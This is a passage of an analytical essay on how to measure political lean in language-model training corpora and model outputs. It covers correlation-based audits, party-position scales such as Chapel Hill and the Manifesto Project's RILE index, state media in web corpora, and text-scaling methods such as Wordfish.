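| Admit more migrants | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Pearson's *r* measures whether two sets of scores rise above and fall below their own averages together. The corpus averages 0.5 and the model 0.8. On welfare, the corpus is above its average and the model is below its own. On police powers the reverse is true, and on the other two policies the corpus and the model both equal their averages. So *r* = −1, a perfect negative correlation.

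Suppose the auditor rewords the last two policies as "expand police powers" and "admit fewer migrants". Their scores change sign, to −0.4 and −0.5 for the corpus and −0.9 and −0.8 for the model. The averages move close to zero and *r* becomes +0.99, although the documents and the model's positions haven't changed. The correlation now mostly reflects that the corpus and the model lean the same way on each policy, whereas before it reflected whether the model leaned furthest left where the corpus did.

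The eight issues in Ceron and colleagues' audit resemble the reworded list, since support counts as left on four and as right on four. Across the issues as worded, the scores for Dolma and Dolmino have a correlation of 0.95. If issues are reversed where necessary so that support is always left-wing, the correlation drops to 0.65. The average correlation of 0.88 between corpora and models could also change, by an amount that depends on the models' scores.

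So the 0.88 is good evidence that the models usually take the same side as their training data, but weaker evidence that they hold stronger opinions on issues where the data leans more strongly. The earlier version of the study gives at least one sign of this second relationship, since the OLMo 2 models were roughly neutral on law and order, the issue where Dolma leans least. The clearest exception was open foreign policy, which the base model supported even though its pretraining data took no clear side.

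The correlation also can't show which text a model's opinions came from. Dolma 3, its companion Dolmino 3, RefinedWeb (the web text behind Falcon) and the Pile (the corpus behind Pythia) have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another on the eight issues, so a model whose stances match one of them will match the others nearly as well. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause. The experiment by Feng and colleagues, who trained models further on partisan text, gives more direct evidence that training text can change a model's answers.

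Xu and colleagues had 32 points instead of eight and found lower correlations with Dolma, 0.63 for one OLMo model (95% interval about 0.36 to 0.80) and 0.57 for another. These correlations also depend on the poles, because support means agreement with the Court, whose rulings were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative. Both OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey responses of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

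But GPT-4o also matched Dolma better than it matched any of those groups, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data, which may well resemble Dolma. Llama 3 70B, which scored the documents, may also tend to score them as closer to the opinions it expresses than they are. If language models express similar opinions, this bias would make any corpus Llama scored seem to match them better than it does.

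### Which issues, how broadly worded, and how found

All eight of Ceron and colleagues' issues lean left in Dolma, but a different list would have given a more mixed picture. For the earlier version, they grouped Dolma's politically engaged documents by topic, and their classifier labelled 234 documents in the gun control group right and 98 left. In Dolmino, a group on religion and evolution had 635 right-labelled documents and 425 left-labelled ones. These labels apply to whole documents, so they aren't directly comparable with stances on a policy, but the right-labelled documents on guns did strongly favour gun ownership. Neither topic fits the definitions of the eight issues, which came from European questionnaires, whereas an American list would almost certainly have included guns.

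The wording can also decide which side appears to have a majority. The survey behind Xu and colleagues' study asked about two abortion rulings. In *June Medical Services v. Russo*, the Court struck down a state law that restricted abortion clinics, and 56.9% of respondents agreed with the decision. In *Gonzales v. Carhart*, it upheld a federal ban on one late-term procedure, and 55.0% agreed. An auditor who asked about only one of these rulings would report a liberal majority if it was the first and a conservative majority if it was the second. Text on the web could divide in the same way.

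A broad issue hides such differences, as an axis does. "Liberal society" covers civil rights, minority protections, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, and it accounts for 28% of the stances counted in Dolma. The documents in a corpus could support gender equality and oppose transgender rights, and the score would show only the net result. Narrow questions avoid this, but each applies to fewer documents, and an auditor needs many more questions to cover politics as a whole.

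Broad labels can also mean different things when applied to documents and to models. To label documents, Ceron and colleagues define restrictive financial policy as budget cuts, fiscal conservatism, debt reduction and spending restraint. Yet in ProbVAA, agreeing to tax air traffic more heavily counts as support for the same policy. A document calling for spending cuts and a model endorsing a higher air traffic tax could therefore both count as supporters. In the earlier version, Ceron and colleagues didn't assign this issue to the left or right, because either side may want to reduce a deficit in its own way. In the current version, they count support as right-wing.

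The auditor also has to find the documents, and the search can favour one kind of text. Xu and colleagues included the names of the parties to each case to make their searches more precise. This probably favours pages that discuss court cases over those that simply argue about the death penalty or guns. Their printed example for *McDonald v. Chicago* is a long history of Barack Obama's record on gun control that mentions the ruling only in passing. They tested the search by repeatedly leaving out a random 20% of the documents it had found, and the averages hardly moved. This shows that the averages don't depend on a few documents, but not what different keywords would have found, since every document came from the same keywords.

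Ceron and colleagues avoided keywords, but in the earlier version they looked for stances only in documents that their classifier had already labelled left or right. The classifier could easily have labelled a page that combined left-wing and right-wing positions, such as the Polish column, as "neutral", and the page's stances would then have been missing from every count. An auditor who wants the issue scores to be independent of a left–right scale should select documents by topic or label stances in the whole sample.

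### Mixed views and moderate views

The best-known argument for keeping issues separate comes from research on voters. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), the political scientist David Broockman argued that averaging people's issue positions makes mixed views look moderate. One voter might want the government to take over all hospitals and to deport every illegal immigrant, while another wants slightly larger health subsidies and slightly tighter border controls. Each has one left-wing and one right-wing position, so both average out at the centre, but only the second is a moderate.

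Fowler, Hill and colleagues replied in *Moderates* (2023) that many Americans who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers really hold moderate views. Policies differ in how far they go, so a moderate will often accept one side's mild proposals and reject its drastic ones. Someone might support background checks for gun buyers and oppose a ban on handguns, which looks like one liberal answer and one conservative one. This predictable pattern distinguishes moderates from people with unusual combinations of strong views. Averaging answers over many questions also cancels out some of the random error in each answer.

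This defence of averaging voters' answers doesn't justify averaging the stances in a corpus. Fowler and colleagues could look for patterns because each respondent had answered many questions, but most web pages take a position on no more than one or two policies. An auditor can rarely tell whether a page's author is a moderate or has a mixture of strong views.

Broockman's objection also applies within a single issue. If half the documents on immigration support open borders and half support stopping all immigration, the score is 0. It is also 0 if half support slightly more visas and half support slightly fewer. Xu and colleagues' five-point scale wouldn't separate these cases, because it measures how strongly a document supports a given statement, and a writer can strongly support a small change. To separate them, an auditor could list several policies for each issue, from mild to drastic,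 and report the support for each. A document that partly agrees with both sides would still drop out of the score as neutral, so the auditor should also report the number of neutral documents.

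## Can party positions from many countries supply the axes?

Issue-by-issue coding gives an auditor a list of scores but no agreed way to combine them. Parties also have to combine positions on many issues before every election, because voters choose between whole packages. Political scientists have measured those packages for decades in dozens of countries. An auditor who uses their axes can say that someone else chose the issues and the weights, for reasons unrelated to language models.

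### Asking experts

The best-known expert placements of parties in Europe come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which has run in waves since 1999. *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020) describes a wave covering 277 parties in 32 countries: the 28 states then in the EU, plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The team contacted 1,803 specialists, and 421 completed the survey. Each expert rated the parties of one country, and a party's published score is the average of the experts' ratings.

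One question covers the party's overall ideology, from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Another uses the same range for economic issues only, with parties that want an active government on the left and parties that want a smaller role for it on the right. A third covers social and cultural values and is called *GAL–TAN*, short for green, alternative and libertarian versus traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Parties that favour wider personal freedoms, such as abortion rights and same-sex marriage, go near the GAL end, while those that favour order and tradition, and want the government to be a moral authority, go near the TAN end.

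Experts can't rate millions of web pages, but an auditor could give a language model the survey's wording and have it score each document from 0 to 10. Another option is to train a classifier on speeches and manifestos, labelling each text with its party's expert score. But every text from a party then gets the same label, whether it is about pensions or abortion, so the classifier could do well just by recognising the party's name or country. Testing it on parties and countries absent from the training data would show how much it relies on this shortcut.

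The party scores vary in quality too. Only two experts completed the survey for Luxembourg, and only two for Cyprus. ParlGov, the database behind the ten-by-ten grid described earlier, averages several expert surveys, including Chapel Hill. When a party has no expert score on an axis, ParlGov uses the average for its party family. A green party without a score, for example, gets the average green party's position, which may be a reasonable guess but isn't evidence about that party.

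An auditor also has to decide how much weight to give each party. The 2019 survey includes 13 parties from Slovakia and nine from Germany, which has about 15 times as many people. If the auditor sets the centre at the average of all the parties' positions, Slovakia will have more influence on it than Germany. Using the midpoint of the experts' scale, 5, avoids this, but the centre then depends on the experts' judgment of where it lies.

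### Coding manifestos

The Manifesto Project takes its evidence from parties' own election programmes, which its researchers have collected and coded since 1979 (Volkens 2002, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*). Coders divide each manifesto into quasi-sentences, which are sentences or parts of sentences that make a single statement. For example, "We will cut income tax and hire more police" contains two. Coders then assign each quasi-sentence to one category, and the standard scheme has 56 categories in seven domains. The result for each party is the percentage of its manifesto in each category.

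This procedure transfers to web pages more directly than expert placement does, because a coder can apply the categories to any sentence. Decades of hand-coded manifestos also provide training data for a classifier. The auditor could use the classifier to label every sentence in a document, then combine the labels the same way as for a party.

This approach may not work well, though. Ceron and colleagues report that small fine-tuned models, including the kind two of them had used in 2023 to estimate party positions, performed poorly on documents from their pool. On US news articles, two fine-tuned versions of a newer small model, ModernBERT, reached F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.59, while their final pair of larger, prompted models reached 0.73.

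Manifestos differ from web text in ways that could explain some of this. Nearly every sentence in a manifesto is political, so a classifier trained on manifestos may give a recipe a political label, like a left–right classifier. A manifesto also presents the views of the party that wrote it, while a news article often quotes people its author disagrees with. A sentence such as "The minister said hospitals need more money" would count towards welfare expansion even if the rest of the article argued against the minister.

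### Which sentences count as left and right

The Manifesto Project combines its categories into a left–right index called *RILE*. It uses 26 of the 56 categories, 13 for each side:

| Subject | Counts as right | Counts as left |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign affairs and defence | support for the military | opposition to the military; peace; anti-imperialism; international cooperation |
| Government and rights | freedom and human rights; constitutionalism; political authority | democracy |
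| Economy | free enterprise; incentives; free trade; economic orthodoxy | market regulation; economic planning; protectionism; controlled economy; nationalisation |
| Welfare and education | limiting the welfare state | expanding the welfare state; expanding education |
| Society | national way of life; traditional morality; law and order; social harmony | support for labour groups |

The index is

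RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N

where R and L are the numbers of right and left sentences and N is the number of all sentences in the manifesto. It runs from −100, if every sentence is in a left category, to +100, if every sentence is in a right one.

Several of these assignments differ from those of Ceron and colleagues. They count support for environmental protection as left, but the environment is in neither RILE list. Their "open foreign policy" category, which counts as left, covers both international cooperation and trade, while RILE puts support for international cooperation on the left and support for free trade on the right. They also put civil rights in "liberal society", which counts as left, while RILE has "freedom and human rights" on the right. That RILE category includes individualism and freedom from bureaucracy, which helps explain its position. The protection of minorities mostly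 falls under other RILE categories, which are in neither list. Even so, an article defending free speech could count as left-wing in one audit and right-wing in the other.

RILE also counts support for traditional morality as right but doesn't count opposition to it, which has its own category, as left. A corpus of 1,000 sentences with 50 defending traditional morality, 50 attacking it and the rest about gardening would score +5, even though the two sides are equal. This doesn't affect the Polish column, whose calls for larger child benefits count as left and whose opposition to same-sex marriage counts as right. But if its author changed sides on marriage, those sentences would stop counting toward the score instead of counting as left.

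### Dividing by all sentences

RILE also divides by the total number of sentences, so adding sentences on unrelated topics pulls a party's score towards zero. A manifesto with 10 right sentences, 20 left ones and 70 in other categories scores 100 × (10 − 20)/100 = −10. If the party adds 200 sentences about museums and sports, the score becomes 100 × (10 − 20)/300 = −3.3. This makes the party look as if it has moved most of the way to the centre, although its positions haven't changed.

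Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences From Coded Political Texts*, introduced a scale that leaves out the other sentences:

log ratio = ln((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5))

A manifesto with 10 right sentences and 20 left ones scores ln(10.5/20.5) = −0.67, whether it has 100 sentences in total or 300. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the score defined when one side has no sentences. Because the scale depends on the ratio, doubling the number of left sentences changes the score by about the same amount whether the count goes from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200.

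Dividing by all sentences, as RILE does, is defensible for a manifesto. A party has limited space and chooses what to emphasise, so one that devotes 30 of 300 sentences to left–right issues may care less about them than one that devotes 30 of 100. In a pretraining corpus, most of the text is about other things, and how much depends on how the developers filtered and mixed their sources rather than on a choice about which issues to emphasise.

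Ceron and colleagues' counts show how much this matters. They classified whole documents and didn't use RILE's categories, but both formulas work with their left and right labels. The last two rows cover data used after pretraining, first to teach OLMo 3 to follow instructions and then to train it on preferred answers.

| Data | Left | Right | All documents | RILE formula | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
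| Dolma 3 | 18,196 | 10,260 | 473,837 | −1.7 | −0.57 |
| RefinedWeb | 6,089 | 2,676 | 194,335 | −1.8 | −0.82 |
| The Pile | 7,807 | 3,060 | 174,849 | −2.7 | −0.94 |
| OLMo 3 instruction data | 3,289 | 523 | 144,927 | −1.9 | −1.84 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 4,205 | 941 | 223,736 | −1.5 | −1.50 |

The preference data has 4.5 left documents for every right one, compared with 1.8 in Dolma 3, yet its RILE score is the most balanced of the five because so little of the data is political. All five scores are also close to zero on a scale of −100 to +100, so a reader who knew RILE only from manifestos would conclude that none of the data leans much either way.

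The log ratio is unreliable for texts with few left or right sentences. A page with one left sentence and no right ones scores ln(0.5/1.5) = −1.10, which is further left than the manifesto with 20 left sentences and 10 right ones. On the usual approximation, the standard error is about 1.6 for the page and 0.4 for the manifesto, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from the page's score. Adding up the sentences across a corpus and calculating one ratio is safer than averaging the ratios of individual pages.

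The log ratio doesn't fix the category lists either. In the corpus with 50 sentences on each side of traditional morality, the log ratio with RILE's lists is ln(50.5/0.5) = +4.6, which would indicate an overwhelmingly right-wing corpus. The auditor could avoid this by comparing each category with its opposite. Comparing support for traditional morality with opposition to it gives 0, as it should.

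### How well RILE measures parties

Political scientists have criticised RILE for more than its formula. In *Two is better than one?*, Trastulli objects that RILE and most similar indexes assume a single left–right dimension and that researchers derived them at least partly from patterns in the data. He tests a theory-based alternative on western European parties from 1999 to 2019. *The Left-Right Ideology*, from the Mannheim research centre MZES, starts from the view that party competition changes what "left" and "right" mean, so an index with the same categories for every country and decade can miss the change.

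RILE also makes parties leapfrog one another on the left–right scale over time, which Flentje, König and Marbach (2017) consider implausible in *Assessing the validity of the manifesto common space scores*. A party's score would move if it wrote more about education in one election and more about crime in the next, even if its positions stayed the same.

One response has been to keep the coded manifestos and replace the fixed weights. König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013), in *Estimating Party Positions across Countries and Time*, estimated positions for more than 388 European parties using a statistical model that accounts for country and period. Some evidence from outside Europe supports RILE. *Manifestos and ideology* (2022) examines 98 manifestos by 61 parties in five Latin American countries and finds that the RILE positions are quite similar to some other assessments of those parties.

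That agreement is reassuring about parties, but less so about web pages. A manifesto can run to hundreds of sentences, so odd assignments may partly cancel out. Most web pages are shorter and stick to one subject. A page defending freedom of speech has no sentences on welfare to offset a doubtful label.

### One space for East and West

Axes drawn from party positions in many countries are useful only if a score means roughly the same thing in each country. The evidence for this is fairly good on the economic axis. Researchers have asked experts in Europe, Latin America, the United States and several other countries to rate identical descriptions of invented parties. The experts used the economic scale in detectably different ways, but the differences were small.

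Even if experts everywhere mean the same thing by a 7, the positions that go together can differ from place to place. *Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West* (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, 2006) compared 171 parties in 23 countries. In western Europe, parties on the economic left tended to be near the GAL end and those on the economic right near the TAN end. In the post-communist countries the link was reversed. Parties on the economic left tended to be traditional and authoritarian, while pro-market parties were more socially liberal.

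They attribute this to how communism ended. Communist parties had combined state ownership with authoritarian rule, and their opponents wanted markets and personal freedom, so the new party systems began with a different division from the one familiar in the West. Malka and colleagues found a similar pattern in citizens' attitudes in many of these countries.

The economic and GAL–TAN axes can place parties from Poland and Portugal in a common space, provided the auditor keeps the two axes separate. A single combined scale would separate western European parties well but group quite different eastern European parties near the centre.

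Two axes may also miss newer divisions. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 years of party placements to examine a conflict over European integration and immigration. An auditor could put immigration on the social axis, but European integration has no obvious place on either, and is unlikely to occur to someone who started from American politics.

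### China

The Chapel Hill survey has no equivalent for China, where the Communist Party has no legal rivals and the eight other permitted parties accept its leadership. Surveys of citizens are the nearest substitute. *China's Ideological Spectrum* (Pan and Xu, 2018) analysed a large online survey on politics, economics, nationalism and social values. Respondents who preferred authoritarian rule were more likely than those who preferred democratic institutions to support nationalism, state intervention in the economy and traditional social values, and less likely to support market reforms.

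This pattern resembles the protection–freedom axis, and each group combines positions from the left and right of an American scale. A Chinese blog post that calls for privatisation and defends gay rights would score 0 on a left–right scale with equal weights, like the Polish column. But in Pan and Xu's data those two positions tend to go together, and the post lies towards one end of the range of opinion.

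The respondents chose to take an online political survey, so they don't represent the Chinese population. Pan and Xu also found that individual opinions were only loosely connected and that people didn't simply divide into supporters and opponents of the regime, so a single Chinese axis would lose information too. Still, the study shows that an auditor can learn something about the structure of opinion in a country without free parties. This is harder to learn from published text, because the government influences what people can publish as well as what they think.

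### For or against a government

Where a government controls the press, outlets it owns or directs produce much of the political text. Waight, Yang and colleagues explain in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that if a country bans its media from criticising the government, less criticism exists in that country's language, so less of it can enter the training data. A government may influence a model built abroad in this way even if it is thinking only of its own citizens.

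In the research behind this article, published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight and colleagues found text coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training corpora. Models they trained further on such text became more favourable to the Chinese government. The team has since repeated its audits on current models, and every model gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language were more pro-government relative to English where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). Countries with less press freedom differ in many other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that media control is responsible.

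The relevant contrast here is whether a text favours or criticises a government, not whether it leans left or right. A government's position on the left–right scale can change when a new party takes office. In Britain, a pro-government article was pro-Conservative in June 2024 and pro-Labour a month later. An auditor can treat support for a named government as another issue and score it in the same way as a policy. Adding up support for all governments would put an article praising the Russian government and one praising the Ukrainian government on the same side.

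Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, audited state media in FineWeb, a public web corpus, and in its multilingual companion. They matched web addresses to a database of state media outlets and separated outlets whose content the state controls from those with editorial independence, such as the BBC. The resulting dataset contains 118 million articles in 114 languages.

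In the English data, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, mainly because independent outlets' share of all pages fell. State media as a whole went from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19%, which means controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more than controlled ones.

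The result also depends on how the database classifies outlets. In 2025 it moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This change makes 58.3% of the American state media pages in the English data count as controlled, up from none. The controlled share of all state media pages rises under either set of labels, from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels and from 39% to 93% with the newer ones. But the label describes who runs an outlet, not what its articles support, so Voice of America and China's Xinhua both count as controlled even though they rarely take the same side.

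State media is a tiny share of English web text but a much larger share in some other languages. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and most of those pages come from controlled outlets. In Norwegian Nynorsk the share is 7.7%, all from independent broadcasters. For Chinese it is only 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text. The Chinese figure covers only pages on the outlets' own websites, so it would miss state media articles that commercial sites reprinted.

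Li and colleagues also compared Russian and Ukrainian state media. The two took opposing positions on Crimea, but they also differed in their choice of subjects. Russia's English-language outlets covered international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrated on Ukraine. An audit that counted only stances would miss this difference. It would also miss criticism that censorship had blocked, because unpublished articles don't appear in a corpus.

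Evidence from models' answers suggests that different issues matter for different countries. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) took 60 political issues from American and Chinese national news outlets and wrote 36,000 test prompts, in English and Chinese, for models from both countries. On issues related to China, the language of the prompt had a larger effect than the model's country of origin, especially on sovereignty or human rights. On American governance and foreign policy, the country of origin was the better predictor.

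The language effect would be expected if Chinese and English training text differ on these subjects, but Lim and Röttger measured answers and didn't examine the text. A model's origin can also affect its answers for reasons unrelated to its pretraining corpus. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a model may refuse to repeat criticism that was in its training data. An auditor who wants to know what a corpus contains has to label its documents directly, in each language, on issues such as sovereignty that a space built from European parties would leave out.

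## Can the axes be learned from the text instead of chosen?

In party spaces, experts or coders still decide what each axis covers and which end is which. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by working from word counts alone, without listing issues or labeling documents. Writers who disagree about politics tend to use different words, so researchers can use a statistical model to look for the pattern of word use that best separates a set of texts, then use that pattern as the axis.

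### Wordfish

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, introduced the best-known model of this kind, *Wordfish*, and used it to place German parties between 1990 and 2005. Wordfish treats the number of times word j appears in document i as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. The average of that distribution, λᵢⱼ, depends on four quantities:

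log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

Here αᵢ accounts for the document's length and ψⱼ for how common the word is overall. The document's political position is θᵢ, and the word's weight, βⱼ, is how strongly the word's use changes with that position.

Suppose "competitive" has a weight of +0.5 and would appear four times in a document at position 0. In an equally long document, the model predicts 4 × e^0.5, or about 6.6, appearances at position +1 and about 2.4 at −1. "Exploitation", with a weight of −0.5, would appear more often at −1 and less often at +1. A word like "Monday" should have a weight near 0, so it gives almost no information about position.

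The researcher observes only the counts, and has to estimate all four quantities from them. Riesch (2025), in *Wordkrill*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Make starting guesses from the raw word frequencies.
2. Treat the guesses about words as correct, and find the document lengths and positions that best fit the counts.
3. Rescale the positions so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1.
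4. Treat the documents' values as correct, and find the word frequencies and weights that best fit the counts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

The resulting axis is still a list of weights, but the weights apply to words instead of stances and come from the data.

### Direction, scale and centre

The word counts don't determine the direction or scale of the axis. Word weights and positions enter the Wordfish formula only as the product βⱼθᵢ, which stays the same if both change sign. The model therefore fits equally well with the socialists at either end, and the researcher has to say which end is the left. Doubling every position and halving every weight also leaves the product unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary too.

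The centre is arbitrary for a similar reason. Adding a constant c to every position adds cβⱼ to the formula for each word, and lowering ψⱼ by the same amount cancels this. Step 3 sets the average position to 0 by convention.

If an auditor fits Wordfish to a corpus, the average document will be at 0 even if every page is socialist. Fitting two corpora together would show which has the higher average, but not whether either leans left.

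### A map of newspapers

In *Machine-learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022) made the most ambitious attempt to learn political axes from media text. They collected about 3 million articles published in 2019 and 2020 by 100 media outlets, mostly American. They used software to sort the articles by topic, then analyzed the 779,174 on the topics they selected. They deleted direct quotations to leave only the journalists' own words.

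For each topic, they took the 100,000 most common phrases of up to three words and gave each one an information score:

Iᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

Pᵢⱼ is the share of all phrase occurrences that are phrase i in newspaper j, Pᵢ is the phrase's total share, and Pⱼ is the newspaper's total share. The score is 0 if every newspaper uses a phrase at the same rate, and highest for common phrases that some newspapers use much more than others.

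Many high-scoring phrases have nothing to do with politics. "Squawk Box", the name of a CNBC programme, identifies CNBC almost perfectly. D'Alonzo and Tegmark therefore removed any phrase with more than 90% of its occurrences in one newspaper, along with journalists' names and fragments of longer phrases. They then checked the top 1,000 remaining phrases for each topic by hand and discarded any that were vague, ambiguous or off-topic.

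This left a table of counts for each topic, with a row for each phrase and a column for each newspaper. They approximated each table with, usually, three components. Each component assigns a number to every phrase and every newspaper, and the product of the two numbers is its contribution to the expected count or, as in Wordfish, to the logarithm of that count. The first component mostly reflects how common each phrase is and how much each newspaper publishes, and the other two serve as axes.

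On Black Lives Matter, the first of these axes separated left-leaning from right-leaning outlets. The conservative site PJ Media used "riots" about once per article, and the *New York Times* used it about once every fifty articles. Outlets' positions on this axis correlated at 0.90 with their positions on the main abortion axis, far more strongly than economic and social positions correlated in chatbot conversations. The two comparisons differ because both newspaper topics are social, but American outlets' positions on different issues clearly go together.

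Military spending produced a different pattern. CNN, Fox News and *National Review* appeared close together, well away from outlets that often used phrases like "military industrial complex". D'Alonzo and Tegmark call this *establishment bias*, which separates outlets that usually accept claims by governments and large corporations from those that usually challenge them. When they combined the axes from all the topics, most fell into a left–right cluster or an establishment cluster, which became the two axes of their final map.

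### Agreement with human ratings

D'Alonzo and Tegmark compared their map with existing ratings of 44 newspapers. AllSides rated 12 of them "right" or "lean right". When they counted the 12 rightmost newspapers on their map as right-leaning, the two classifications agreed on 40 of the 44, or 91%. On the establishment axis, the map's classification agreed with another set of ratings on 42 of the 44, or 95%.

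Those figures are well above chance. Choosing 12 newspapers at random would produce about 60% agreement on average, and choosing the 17 establishment-critical ones at random about 53%. Because both left–right classifications have 12 right-leaning newspapers, the four disagreements must be two in each direction, so the map identified 10 of AllSides' 12. It also identified 16 of the 17 establishment-critical newspapers. The left–right comparison puts left-leaning and centrist newspapers in one group, so it doesn't test whether the map separates them.

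Some of the errors come from counting phrases without considering how they are used. *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, was placed on the right because it often uses the word "socialism", which right-leaning outlets use as an insult. *The American Conservative* was placed near the centre for another reason. It is to the right on abortion and immigration but to the left on foreign intervention, so its scores cancelled out, much like those of the Polish column.

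When the map and the ratings disagreed, the researchers had to decide which was wrong. They treated the placement of *Jacobin* as an error in their method, but thought their method might have done better than AllSides on the site *Anti War*. AllSides rated the site "right", while the map put it on the left, which fitted its mission statement better. Both judgements look reasonable, but the researchers did not derive them from the phrase counts.

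### Text-based ideal points

Wordfish can mistake a difference in topic for a difference in position, because a party that writes more about farming will use more farming words. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) reduces this problem by estimating topics and positions together, so that an author's position depends on word choice within each topic. On immigration, for example, US senators at one end of the scale wrote about "Dreamers", and those at the other about "homeland security".

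Political scientists often estimate senators' positions from their votes, and Vafa and colleagues compared their model's text-based estimates with these. For speeches in three sessions of the Senate, the model's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the vote-based ones, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for Wordfish. For tweets, the correlations were 0.94 for the model and 0.87 for Wordfish. The model never used votes or party labels, so this is good evidence that word choice alone can separate American politicians by party.

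The model still relies on word counts, so it can mistake criticism of a policy for support. It placed Jeff Sessions, a conservative senator, among the moderates partly because he attacked DACA, the programme protecting people brought to the country illegally as children, and mostly liberals mentioned the programme. The method also requires an author for each text, and Vafa and colleagues dropped senators with fewer than 24 speeches. An auditor with a corpus of web pages would probably have to treat each website as an author, which makes little sense for a forum where people argue with each other.

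### Any rotation fits equally well

Models with more than one dimension leave another choice open. Riesch extends Wordfish to several dimensions by giving each word and each document one number per dimension and adding up the products. In two dimensions, the part of the formula that depends on position becomes

βⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + βⱼ₂θᵢ₂

Rotating the axes changes the individual numbers but not this sum, as long as the words and documents rotate together. Suppose a document has an economic score of −1 and a social score of +1, and a word has weights of 1 and 0. The sum is −1. Now replace the two axes with the left–right and protection–freedom axes, e + s and e − s, each divided by √2 to keep the scale the same. The document's scores become 0 and −1.41, and the word's weights become 0.71 and 0.71. The sum is still −1. (Strictly, this is a 45-degree rotation with one axis flipped.)

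Word counts can't show whether the "real" axes are economic and social or left–right and protection–freedom, because both pairs predict exactly the same counts for every document.

Riesch's model requires positions on each dimension to have a variance of 1 and to be uncorrelated with positions on the others. These constraints don't determine the rotation, because any rotation preserves them. Because the learned dimensions can't correlate, the model also can't be used to test whether economic and social positions go together. Riesch acknowledges that this can distort the results when the underlying differences are related.

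Within each topic, D'Alonzo and Tegmark use a standard mathematical convention to fix the rotation of the axes. When they combine the topics, they rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that each lines up with one of the two clusters. The rotated coordinates determine each topic's weight on each axis of the final map. Without this rotation, each axis would probably have mixed left–right and establishment bias, making it harder to name, though the axes would have described the same correlations equally well.

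### When the main contrast isn't left against right

An axis learned from text shows a large difference in word use, which may have little to do with ideology. Models that learn such axes should work well on legislative speech, because most of it is political, but even there researchers have found axes that reflect other differences.

- **Government and opposition.** Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) ran Wordfish on each parliamentary debate separately and then combined the results. In Ireland, the positions strongly reflected whether a legislator's party was in government, and parties that switched sides changed how they spoke.
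- **European integration and nationality.** Proksch and Slapin (2010), in *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches*, found that Wordfish positions reflected disagreements over integration and differences between countries more than left and right.
- **Seniority.** *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text* combined US senators' votes with their words and found two stable dimensions. One was ideological, and the other reflected whether senators held leadership roles.
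- **Time.** Riesch fitted two dimensions to German manifestos from 2013, 2017 and 2021, and they roughly matched the economic and GAL–TAN axes. A third mostly separated the manifestos by year.

Web text is much more varied than parliamentary speech. In an unfiltered corpus, the largest contrast would probably be between subjects, such as cookery and software. Even among political pages, a model could easily find the difference between news reports and forum posts, or between British and American pages.

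Researchers often remove such contrasts in advance. D'Alonzo and Tegmark changed British spellings to American ones, and Vafa and colleagues deleted the names of cities and states so that senators from the same state wouldn't look alike. These steps are sensible if the aim is to measure ideology, but they require researchers to decide beforehand which differences to ignore.

Someone also has to name the axis afterwards, usually by looking at the words with the largest weights. In Riesch's German results, "venture capital" and "exploitation" were at opposite ends of the first dimension, which suggests economics, but the influential words also included "local transport" and the German abbreviation for "cf.". On the second dimension, the model put both the far-left party and the pro-market liberals further towards the conservative end than the Christian Democrats, which is hard to reconcile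 with calling it GAL–TAN. König and colleagues avoid this step by building expert ratings of parties into their model of manifestos, so the axis has a clear meaning, but that meaning comes from the experts.

### Does measuring bias have to be political?

D'Alonzo and Tegmark conclude that "although news bias is inherently political, its measurement need not be". They are right that nobody told the algorithm which outlets or phrases were left-wing. Their rules for discarding phrases concern clarity and relevance, not ideology. They describe the manual screening as a weakness and would like to automate it.

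But automating the screening wouldn't remove the other choices. The researchers picked outlets partly for their "broad diversity of political stances", which made it likely that politics would be a major difference between them. A sample of 100 local newspapers might have produced an axis running from cities to farming areas. The mix of outlets also determines the centre, because the researchers set the average position on each topic to 0. If five outlets sit at −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, and two more are added at +3.5, the average rises to +1. After re-centring, the outlet that was at 0 is at −1, even though its articles are the same.

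If people with opposing politics screened the same phrases and produced nearly the same maps, the screening would be a minor concern. The choice of outlets is harder to defend this way, because whether a sample is politically diverse depends on someone's definition of political diversity. This is one form of a wider circularity problem with choosing axes.

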